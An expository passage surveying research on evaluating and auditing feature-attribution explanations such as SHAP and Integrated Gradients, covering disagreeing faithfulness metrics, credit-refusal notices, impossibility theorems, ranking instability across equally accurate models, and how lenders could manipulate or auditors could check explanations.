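Shanklin and colleagues trace such reversals to three components that every metric of this kind has. The evaluator chooses a set of altered inputs to compare with the original, a rule for assessing the model's response to each one, and a way to combine the assessments. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

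where ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the combination, usually an average. They call this the faithfulness functional, and they rebuilt eight published metrics from it without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table describes five.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared gap between predicted and actual change, with a minus sign | Mean |
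| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Actual drop, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Highlighted features deleted | Actual drop | Single value |
| AOPC | Top features replaced, in sets of increasing size | Actual drop | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only highlighted features kept | Actual drop, with a minus sign | Single value |

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is close to an inverted deletion score. It uses the same assessment as comprehensiveness and differs only in the comparisons. Wickstrøm's settings also fit the scheme. Patch size and replacement value belong to the comparisons, while the choice between an area and a correlation changes the assessment and the combination. ROAR doesn't fit because it trains a new model.

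One condition on the functional is that the evaluator may not use the model's scores to decide which comparisons to include. This rules out keeping only the altered inputs on which an explanation does well, but an evaluator could still compute all eight metrics and report the best one.

The right metric for a list of highlighted words depends on what the list is meant to show. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on those words, and sufficiency tests whether those words alone would be enough to produce it.

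### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues work through the case of the adverse action notice, in which a US lender gives its principal reasons for refusing credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them.

In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing which factors to list in the notice to an applicant, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and the score of an approved reference profile, and divides that difference among the factors using a form of the Shapley value. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

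Shanklin and colleagues show that the lender's method is equivalent to choosing the notice with the best score on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The score is calculated by replacing some of the applicant's factors with the reference values. A notice scores well if replacing more of the factors it lists tends to go with larger falls in the estimated risk. The lender's method therefore implies a standard of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the purpose of the notice justifies that standard.

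The purpose of a notice fairly clearly favours a reference profile close to the approval line, because a notice should help applicants see where they fell short. The official interpretation also supports this choice, since one of its two example methods compares applicants with people at or just above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

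The choice of comparison group can change the reason an applicant receives. In the loan example, comparing the applicant with the average approved applicant made income the principal reason. If the lender instead uses people just above the approval line, and they average $58,000 and 1.2 missed payments, the contributions are −0.3 for income and −0.9 for missed payments, so missed payments become the principal reason again.

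The guidance is much less clear when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

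Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in a different case. When two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this rule would give neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice don't settle how to rank factors that act together. A lender could defend either rule, and the same applicant could get different reasons depending on which one it chose.

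### Choosing the model for its explanation

None of these choices changes the model. An analyst who also chooses the model has many more results to pick from, because equally accurate models can have different explanations. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) studies the search among such models for one with a convenient explanation. The name refers to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many statistical analyses and reports the one with a significant result.

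Sharma's team trained a random forest, a standard model made of many decision trees, on each of 23 public data sets. Automated software then spent an hour per data set training alternative models. The team kept the alternatives that were more accurate than the forest and checked whether the forest's most important feature, according to SHAP, had dropped out of their top three. It stayed in the top three of every alternative for about a third of the data sets, and dropped out in almost all of the alternatives for a similar share.

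The second group is less worrying than it sounds, because if nearly every better model gives a feature less importance than the forest does, reporting a better model corrects the forest's explanation. The heart disease data give more reason for concern. Among the models that outperformed the forest, some predicted lower risk for taller people, some predicted higher risk, and some showed no trend. An analyst could publish any of these and truthfully say that it outperformed a standard model.

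A search that targeted both the explanation and the accuracy was faster. For 14 of the 23 data sets, it took less than six minutes to find a more accurate model whose top three features did not include the unwanted one. But for 20 of the 92 features that the team tried to make less important, neither of two different 12-hour searches found an acceptable model.

How easily a feature's SHAP value can be changed depends largely on whether other features contain the same information. In simulations with two nearly identical features, SHAP values moved from one to the other without any loss of accuracy. The less the two features had in common, the more the change reduced accuracy. Sharma and colleagues say that such changes are impossible when all features are independent. That may be true of the best possible model, but "more accurate than a default random forest" is a lower standard, and several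 quite different models may meet it.

They suggest that a reviewer with access to the data could train many plausible models and compare their explanations with the reported one. A value far from the rest would be grounds for suspicion, but not proof. In the data sets where almost every better model disagreed with the forest, an honest analyst who reported the forest would look suspicious too. They present no evidence that anyone has done this in published work.

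An explainer's faithfulness score also depends on the model being explained. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP's score on one faithfulness metric, AOPC, ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 across similarly accurate models of California house prices. A benchmark that uses only one of these models could overstate or understate how well SHAP does on the others.

### Bad measurement, or different questions?

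Metrics could disagree because some of them are inaccurate or because they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second possibility for the metrics they rebuilt. They reject a third possibility, that people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because all eight metrics use the same standard to evaluate explanations, the model's scores on altered inputs.

Their four-feature example strongly supports this. It involves no sampling or noise, and the model's behavior is fully known, yet the metrics still rank the maps in different orders, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement.

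But many metrics are also flawed as measuring tools. Sarpong and Commey describe 2020 tests by Richard Tomsett and colleagues in which the explainer ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. Some of the metrics also depended strongly on settings in ways their inventors had not documented. Wickstrøm's reversal on MNIST looks like a failure of this kind. Most evaluators who use noise or blur want to know what happens when the information in a region is removed, not what blurring in particular does, and both methods remove it imperfectly. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the replacement value is part of the question being asked or part of how the answer is measured.

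*DocXEval* (2026), a later comparison of explainers for models that read documents, found that several metrics, including AOPC and faithfulness correlation, ranked explainers in similar orders. But infidelity did not correlate with any of the others. It was also unreliable at telling the explainers apart, so the lack of correlation is more likely due to noise than to infidelity measuring something different.

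However, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that infidelity agreed moderately with a new metric, which builds a predictor from the explanations and tests it on new data. Their rank correlation averaged 0.43 over 1,040 combinations of data set, model and data split, almost the same as the 0.45 for faithfulness correlation. Individual correlations are very noisy because each ranking covered only four explainers, but the average includes many of them. Infidelity may therefore work well for some data and settings and badly for others.

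Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence than it appears, because metrics that all delete features share the same errors. Disagreement is easier to interpret. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to explanations that language models wrote for common-sense questions. The tests disagreed on 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. They may still measure different things, but an evaluator couldn't substitute one for the other.

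Metrics can also be tested on pairs of explanations where one is known to be more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful explanation in a pair. Because it is seldom known which explanation is more faithful, the study paired ordinary explanations with random ones and assumed that the random ones were less faithful. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better on this test than the other metrics.

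Scoring real explanations above random ones is a useful minimum requirement for a metric, but it does not show that the metric can choose between two good explainers. Whether a metric meets this requirement also depends on the model, since random highlighting scored well on these two metrics after Hsia and colleagues altered the film-review classifier.

The two causes of disagreement need different treatment. If noise and blur are two imperfect ways to remove the same information, averaging an explainer's rank over both makes sense. Averaging over sufficiency and comprehensiveness makes much less sense, because it mixes the answers to two different questions, and an explainer could come first overall without being the best choice for either. An evaluator can get some idea of which case applies by repeating each metric with new random draws and other defensible replacements. If a metric's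 own ranking keeps changing, it is too unstable to show which explainer is better. If each ranking stays about the same and the metrics still disagree, more computation won't resolve the disagreement, and the evaluator has to decide which question matters for the intended use.

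## If nobody has tampered with the map, does it answer the evaluator's question?

It may not, even if the provider is honest and the evaluator fixed every setting in advance. For example, the one-feature model f(x) = sin(2πx) outputs 0 both at x = 1 and at a baseline of x = 0. If we explain the output at x = 1 with Integrated Gradients or SHAP, the attributions must add up to f(1) − f(0), so the feature gets an attribution of 0. But the slope at x = 1 is 2π, or about 6.28, so a small increase in x would raise the output steeply.

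Two other models have the same map:

| Model | Attribution at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| sin(2πx) | 0 | 6.28 |
| −sin(2πx) | 0 | −6.28 |
| 0 for every x | 0 | 0 |

The attributions are all correct, because moving x from 0 to 1 makes no net difference to any of these models. But an evaluator can't learn from the map whether raising x would raise the output.

An uninformative map is a different problem from manipulation, in which the map changes without a matching change in behaviour, as with the bank that hid its reliance on gender. An uninformative map may be what the explainer should produce, but it would produce the same map for models that differ in the respect the evaluator cares about. Controlling who can edit the model helps against manipulation, but it doesn't make the map more informative.

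### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2024, prove that the same thing can happen at any input of any sufficiently flexible model. Their theorem covers explainers with two properties:

- Completeness. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the output at the baseline, or minus the average output if the baseline is a whole data set, as it usually is for SHAP.
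- Linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the attribution that the explainer would give to its function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The paper treats the evaluator's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income near this applicant, and the alternative that it falls. The evaluator sees only the map and decides whether to reject the null. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is that, for SHAP and Integrated Gradients,

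specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

An evaluator who ignores the map and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and one who always rejects gets 0 + 1 = 1. So no way of reading the map guarantees better results than guessing.

Two models can receive the same attribution even though one rises near the input and the other falls. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the evaluator asks whether a model's output rises between 0.9 and 1.1. In that range, one model outputs x and the other outputs 2 − x, so both output 1 at the input. Below 0.9, each model's output follows a straight line to 1 at x = 0. The attribution is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for both models, so the evaluator has to treat them alike. If the evaluator rejects "rising" with probability p, their sensitivity is at most p and their specificity at most 1 − p.

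Changing the model's output at the baseline can produce any other attribution without changing its behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since a model's output can depend on just one of them. The theorem requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range in question, and the class of models to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ReLU networks of moderate size can reproduce exactly.

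People do draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau's team cites a 2021 paper on cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem is about features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, but the inference can fail there too. Suppose criterion A raises the measure by 0.1 when criterion B also applies and lowers it by 0.1 when B does not. The Shapley value averages the two effects to zero, although A changes the measure in both cases.

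A worst-case theorem does not show whether the bad cases are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study a family of very simple models, which includes f(x) = ax² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. With a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution at that point is 0.36a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.78. For about 31% of these models, the attribution is therefore negative although raising x would raise the output.

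### Ordinary networks on eight data sets

The same paper tests normally trained networks on five tabular data sets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image data sets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10). For each data set, the team trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the true answers, they varied the feature by up to a tenth of its range and ran the network on the altered examples.

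SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient method, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing, but in many cases they didn't. On image data, all the methods were comparable to guessing.

This is weaker evidence against SHAP and Integrated Gradients than it looks, because of how the team read the maps. For the first question, they took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, a rule that fails even for a weighted sum. In the loan example, income had a negative SHAP value because the applicant earned less than average, yet a higher income would have raised the score. Dividing the SHAP value by the difference between the applicant's income and the average would recover the correct weight.

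The reading rule may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average. An input can't be below the minimum, so the sign never flips because the input is below the baseline. The team chose the rule because other researchers use it, and the experiment shows that this common practice is unreliable, but not that a more careful reading would fail as badly on ordinary networks. The theorem covers every possible reading, but only in the worst case.

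The image results are limited in a different way, because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel by a tenth of its range usually has very little effect on a classifier. A radiologist looks at whole regions of a heatmap, and the experiment didn't test regions.

### How simple does the model have to be?

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because the attribution reveals the weight as long as the input differs from the baseline. It also doesn't apply to questions about infinitesimal changes if the evaluator uses the gradient, which answers them by definition. But this second exception is narrow, because a gradient that is correct at every point can still be a poor guide to larger changes, as with the max function. For example, f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) is never more than 0.001 away from x, so for practical purposes it is a straight line with a slope of 1. Yet its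 gradient, 1 + 10 cos(10,000x), swings between −9 and 11.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out how much an evaluator must already know about a model before an explanation adds anything. The evaluator starts with the set of models that fit what they know, which is the type of model and its prediction for one input. The explanation narrows this set to the models that would have received the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that the smaller set cannot produce every pattern of outputs that the larger set can.

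| Explainer | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the evaluator knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slope is limited and can't change faster than a known rate |
| Gradient | any polynomial | the degree and coefficients are limited |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |

The SHAP result holds because, although SHAP uses outputs from all over the input space, the SHAP values for one person depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that person. A deep enough tree can put everyone else in the data set into tiny compartments that share no values with the person. It can then give those people any outputs while the SHAP values stay the same. The proof assumes continuous features, so that two people almost never share an exact value. It doesn't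 carry over directly to real tables, where many people have the same age in years.

Explaining more predictions doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. They also hold when the provider is doing their best to help.

To count as "informative", an explanation only has to rule out something about a tiny region around the input, which may be no use to anyone. Günther and colleagues call this a necessary condition for usefulness but not a sufficient one. An "uninformative" explanation rules nothing out with certainty, but it may still make some behaviours more likely than others, because training doesn't pick a model at random from all possible trees. Günther and colleagues leave that kind of probabilistic inference to future work. The theorems establish only what a map can guarantee, so experiments are still needed to show how often it misleads in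 practice.

### One ranking for many equally good models

Evaluators often want a general ranking of features as well as a map for one input. A common method is to average the size of each feature's SHAP values over a data set. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that such a ranking can't have all of three desirable properties when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated:

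- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a larger attribution than feature k, the ranking puts j above k. This is about matching the attributions, which may themselves misrepresent the model.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could have produced.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP.

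The proof assumes what the paper calls the Rashomon property, which says that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model gives j the larger attribution and another gives it to k. Suppose a ranking were faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it also ranks j above k for the model that gives k the larger attribution, so it isn't faithful to that model.

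The team checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. The main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The paper's formulas for how severe the problem is in particular kinds of model depend on further assumptions, some of which hold only roughly in its own tests.

The theorem is almost obvious, since one fixed ranking can't match two models whose feature rankings differ. Its importance depends on how often equally good models differ in this way. Caraker's team trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the data sets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order, and the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models.

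The team calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch many borderline pairs. But chance can also push the figure up. By the paper's calculation, a pair whose less common order has a true frequency of 5% still has a 7.5% chance of being counted. One counted pair is enough for the whole data set to count as unstable, and this is more likely to happen by chance in data sets with hundreds of correlated pairs. So 68% could be too high or too low, and it doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable.

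Correlation alone isn't enough to cause the problem. In a set of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Their order never changed, because age was about three times as important to the models. In a breast cancer data set, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their order was nearly random, with a flip rate of 48%.

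### What averaging over models buys

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their attributions. If two features differ in importance on average, adding models makes the difference clearer. In simulated data with correlations of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%.

If two features are interchangeable, averaging can't put them in a stable order. Their averages will almost always differ slightly, and chance determines which is higher, so the evaluator has to decide when a gap is small enough to report as a tie. Reporting ties makes the ranking stable but leaves the tied features unordered.

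The number of models needed can be large. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate only from 45% to 30%. The paper reports a rate of zero for 50 models, but the team had trained only 50, so there was probably just one group of 50 to test. The paper's formula suggests that reducing the rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

Whether averaging is appropriate depends on the question. A biologist who wants to know which measurements are associated with cancer shouldn't rely on one random seed, and it is useful to learn that two measurements are interchangeable. An auditor is asking about the lender's current model, so an average over 24 others the lender never used could be misleading. The auditor can give up stability instead, since the ranking for one fixed model doesn't need to match the ranking for a retrained one.

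The other models may still matter to the applicant. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the top reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants. Each reason could accurately reflect its model's attributions, but any advice an applicant took from it would depend partly on the lender's random seed.

### The case for using maps anyway

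Maps are easiest to defend as a source of suspicions to test, such as the suspicion that the horse classifier relied on a source tag. That map didn't need to guarantee anything, because a wrong suspicion would have wasted only one experiment. Günther's team also accepts explanations as useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may not matter much.

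This defence works much better for what a map highlights than for what it leaves out. An auditor who clears a model because the map gives a protected attribute a value near zero has no suspicion to follow up, yet the sine example shows that the value can be zero even where the slope is steep. To check whether the model depends on the attribute, the auditor would do better to vary it and query the model directly.

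Maps are also more useful when the evaluator knows that the model is simple. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, SHAP gives exactly the amount by which each feature's contribution differs from its average. Many models for tabular data may be close enough to such a sum for a map to help. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that this simplicity is why the gradient and related methods did better on tabular data than on images. This is only a conjecture, and they point out that an evaluator can't tell in advance whether a method will work without knowing a lot about the model.

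A provider could supply some of that knowledge. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) proposes that providers attach a plain-language card to each explanation, stating where it holds. Its loan example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. An applicant with no savings is refused and advised to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that saving more would also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also states that a new job or another dependant might change the decision. Without the card, someone could follow the advice, open a checking account and be refused again.

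That example is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would reverse the decision. For SHAP, the proposed card includes several explanations, so the reader can see how stable they are, and a check on whether the values are connected to the prediction at all. They can be connected only if the features don't interact strongly, so a card can also show that an explanation is useless. But the provider has to examine the model itself to write a card, so the evaluator relies on that examination, and on the provider's honesty about it, at least as much as on the map.

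## Can an outside auditor tell whether explanations are made up?

Suppose some loan applicants doubt their lender's honesty and pool the letters explaining its decisions. According to one letter, the lender's model rejects everyone who earns under $40,000 and has missed more than two payments. If another applicant fits that description but got the loan, the explanation is false. This check works only if two applicants are similar enough that one's explanation also applies to the other, and such pairs are very rare when a model uses many features.

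### Explanations in a dispute

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers who debug their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that refuses a loan knows the customer might use the explanation to allege discrimination, so it would prefer one the customer can't contest.

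The bank doesn't have to lie to get one. It picks the explainer, the explainer's settings, the model, and the reference data with which SHAP and some other methods compare the customer. Bordt's team illustrates how much these choices can matter:

- Four explainers gave clearly different maps for the same person and the same income model. One version of SHAP gave a large attribution to the first of 12 features, while another method, DiCE, ranked the ninth highest.
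- In a German credit data set with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. For a typical person, fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for a second.
- A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP maps differed even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- In a toy example with two population groups, changing the reference data from one group to everybody moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

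Most of these are single cases, so they show that a choice can change an explanation completely, but not how often this happens. The team also found that SHAP maps for a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from maps for the same classifier trained on random labels. Both sets of maps may have been faithful, but someone who saw only the maps could not have told which classifier had learned anything about cancer.

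Bordt and colleagues conclude that these explanations can't settle a dispute. A judge could reject an absurd explainer but would have no grounds for choosing between two reasonable ones, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision.

One reply is that a regulator could specify the explainer, its settings and the comparison group in advance, as US guidance on credit refusals does in small part. Bordt's team accepts part of this argument, citing principled ways to set LIME's parameters and saying that a code review could catch some kinds of tampering. Their main answer is that the bank would still choose the model. If a network performs well on the bank's data, an examiner can hardly object to its number of layers, even though that number can affect the explanations.

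A dishonest bank would also learn from a published rule which explainer its model has to fool, and Slack's classifiers show that a model can be built to fool a particular explainer. So the reply seems right that rules would prevent manipulation of the settings, but wrong about manipulation of the model. Rules would stop a lender from shopping among explainers and make different lenders' explanations easier to compare, but they would not make the explanations true.

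### How many letters would the auditor need?

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data an auditor needs to check explanations against decisions. The auditor receives the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each person in a random sample, and can't ask about anyone else.

An explanation can be treated as a region R around the person and a simple rule g that should reproduce the model's decisions within it. The explainer Anchors provides both explicitly. R is a box, such as a range of incomes and a range of missed payments, and g is the rule that everyone in the box gets the same decision. A gradient map implies a linear rule that holds in a small ball around the input, and LIME implies something similar.

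The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ]

If a box contains 200 other applicants and the rule is wrong about ten of them, the local loss is 5%. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, say 10%, and estimates what share of all explanations have a local loss at or above it. An average would be less informative, because an average loss of 10% could mean that every explanation is slightly wrong or that one in ten is worthless.

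The amount of data an auditor needs depends on locality (λ), which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define as the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. A region that contains only the applicant has a local loss of zero, but its explanation is useless. At the other extreme, if one simple rule worked for everybody, the lender could replace the model with that rule.

Suppose a model uses 20 features that are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, and an explanation's box covers half the range of each. The box contains only (1/2)²⁰ of the population, or about one person in a million, even though it covers a wide range of each feature. If applicants are between 20 and 80 years old, for example, it spans 30 years of age.

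| Features the box restricts | Share of people in the box | Neighbours among a million letters | Letters needed for 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 125,000 | 800 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 977 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.95 | 105 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 0 | 10³² |

With a million letters and 20 features, about 39% of the explanations have no neighbour to check them against. Many of the others have only one neighbour, which isn't enough to distinguish a rule that is always wrong from a rule that is wrong half the time.

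An auditor might hope to make up for this by pooling weak evidence from many explanations. The lower bound rules that out in the worst case. It covers every auditing method and any population with at least one continuous feature. For each, there is a model and an explainer with locality λ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of letters n satisfies

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

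Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, one for the threshold and one for the estimated share, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the amount of data the auditor needs grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

The proof uses two families of randomly generated models. In one, about half of the explanations exceed the threshold. In the other, the share is higher by about 4ε, so no single estimate is close enough to both. The models are built so that the auditor learns nothing from a region about which family is the real one until they have seen roughly 1/ε people in it. With too few letters, there is at least a 5/6 chance that both families remain at least 2/5 likely given the evidence. Any answer the auditor gives therefore has at least a 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/3 chance of being wrong.

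This result covers the worst case, and its constants are small. For the 20-feature box and tolerances of 1%, the proof guarantees failure only for audits with far fewer than a million letters. With 100 features, the bound is more than 10²⁴ letters, so the constants hardly matter.

The upper bound comes from a simple procedure. The auditor splits the letters into two piles and checks each explanation in the first pile against the people in the second who fall inside its region. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this needs about

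1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

letters, where ε₁ is the tolerance for the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance for the share. With γ and ε₁ at 0.1 and ε₂ at 0.01, that is about 90,000 letters for a box that restricts three features and 10 billion for one that restricts 20. Short rules about a few columns of a table can therefore be realistic to audit.

Real features are also rarely independent. If the 20 features were really five, each recorded in four nearly identical ways, the box would contain about one person in 32. But a provider can't always enlarge the regions to help the auditor. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres of almost equal size, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule in a ball is either wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most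 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one data point in a billion.

SHAP falls outside this framework because a SHAP value doesn't come with a region or a rule for the people in it. SHAP is no easier to audit, though. An auditor who knows the scores can check that the values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, but false values can pass this check too. In the loan example, the true values of −0.6, −1.0 and −0.2 pass, and so would −1.6, −0.1 and −0.1.

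### Would an expert notice?

Even with unlimited letters, an explanation could pass the audit and still mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) give a simple proof in *How do I fool you?*. If a prohibited feature always has the same value as a harmless one, a model can use the prohibited feature while its explanation mentions only the harmless one. The explanation then predicts every decision correctly, so its local loss is zero.

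Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether misleading explanations would fool people with relevant knowledge. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the other two facts, and made correct predictions for 83% of held-out defendants.

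Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
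| Second explanation | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

The students knew that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but the warning helped little. Their written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

Each group had only about ten people, so the paper's headline figure, that a misleading explanation made trust 9.8 times as likely, depends on a single student who trusted the actual rules. The difference between 70% and 88% is one or two people and may be chance, but the gap between 9.1% and 70% is too large to be chance.

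The students also had no way to check what they saw, so the study shows that legal knowledge is no substitute for access to the model, not that the students were careless. Six other students could explore different explanations and ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that people do better when they choose the questions. Choosing the questions also requires a tool that gives accurate answers, which a provider with opposing interests might not supply.

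### What more access buys

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, but they don't specify what kind. The main kinds of access allow quite different checks.

| The auditor gets | What the auditor can now do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries of their choice | Change one feature and see whether the decision changes | Whether customers get the same model |
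| Model weights and source code | Check the explainer's settings and run other explainers | Which reasonable explanation to prefer |
| Training data | Retrain the model, check the reference data and look for stand-ins for race or gender | Whether the provider chose this model for its explanations |
| A second source of decisions | Compare what customers get with what the provider reports | Why the model decides as it does |
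| A cryptographic proof | Confirm which model and explainer produced an explanation | Whether the explanation is faithful |

An auditor who can query the model can make up for the shortage of neighbours by inventing applicants. In the 20-feature example, the auditor could invent 400 applicants inside the box and estimate the local loss to within about five percentage points, instead of waiting for some 400 million letters. This is harder with real data, because invented applicants may be off-manifold (unlike real applicants), such as a person whose tax doesn't match their income.

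Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions. Such a test would have exposed the bank that hid its reliance on gender behind a flat tax. Their advice seems right for a regulator who wants to know whether a model discriminates, but it is less helpful to a refused applicant, who usually can't query the model and may only want to know which entry in their file to dispute. They also concede that the auditor's tests may look a lot like an explainer, but they care that the auditor designs and runs them.

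Testing decisions has limits too, if the company can change its model once the auditor has left. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, published in August, prove how much room this leaves. In their setting, the auditor checks the decisions for B people. The company may then switch to any model that gives those B people the same decisions. The measure of unfairness is the gap between two groups' approval rates, and the company can always increase it by at least

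(N − B) / s_max

where s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, meaning those it refused in the favoured group and those it approved in the other.

Suppose a certified model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, a gap of ten percentage points. The company could widen the gap by approving the 400 refused men and refusing the 500 approved women, so N is 900. An auditor who can check 100 people does best by picking them all from those 900. The company can still reverse the other 800 decisions, which adds 80 points to the gap.

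A representative audit does slightly worse. If the auditor checks 50 men and 50 women and wants the gap in the sample to be within five points of the true gap, they have to use some of the 100 checks on people whose decisions the company doesn't want to change. The company can then add 84 points to the gap.

These figures are for a company that can fit any pattern of decisions. When Verma and colleagues tried the switch with actual classifiers, the gap grew much less than the bounds allow. For logistic regression on data about criminal defendants, it hardly grew once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. An auditor therefore benefits from knowing that a company is restricted to a simple type of model, even without knowing the model's weights.

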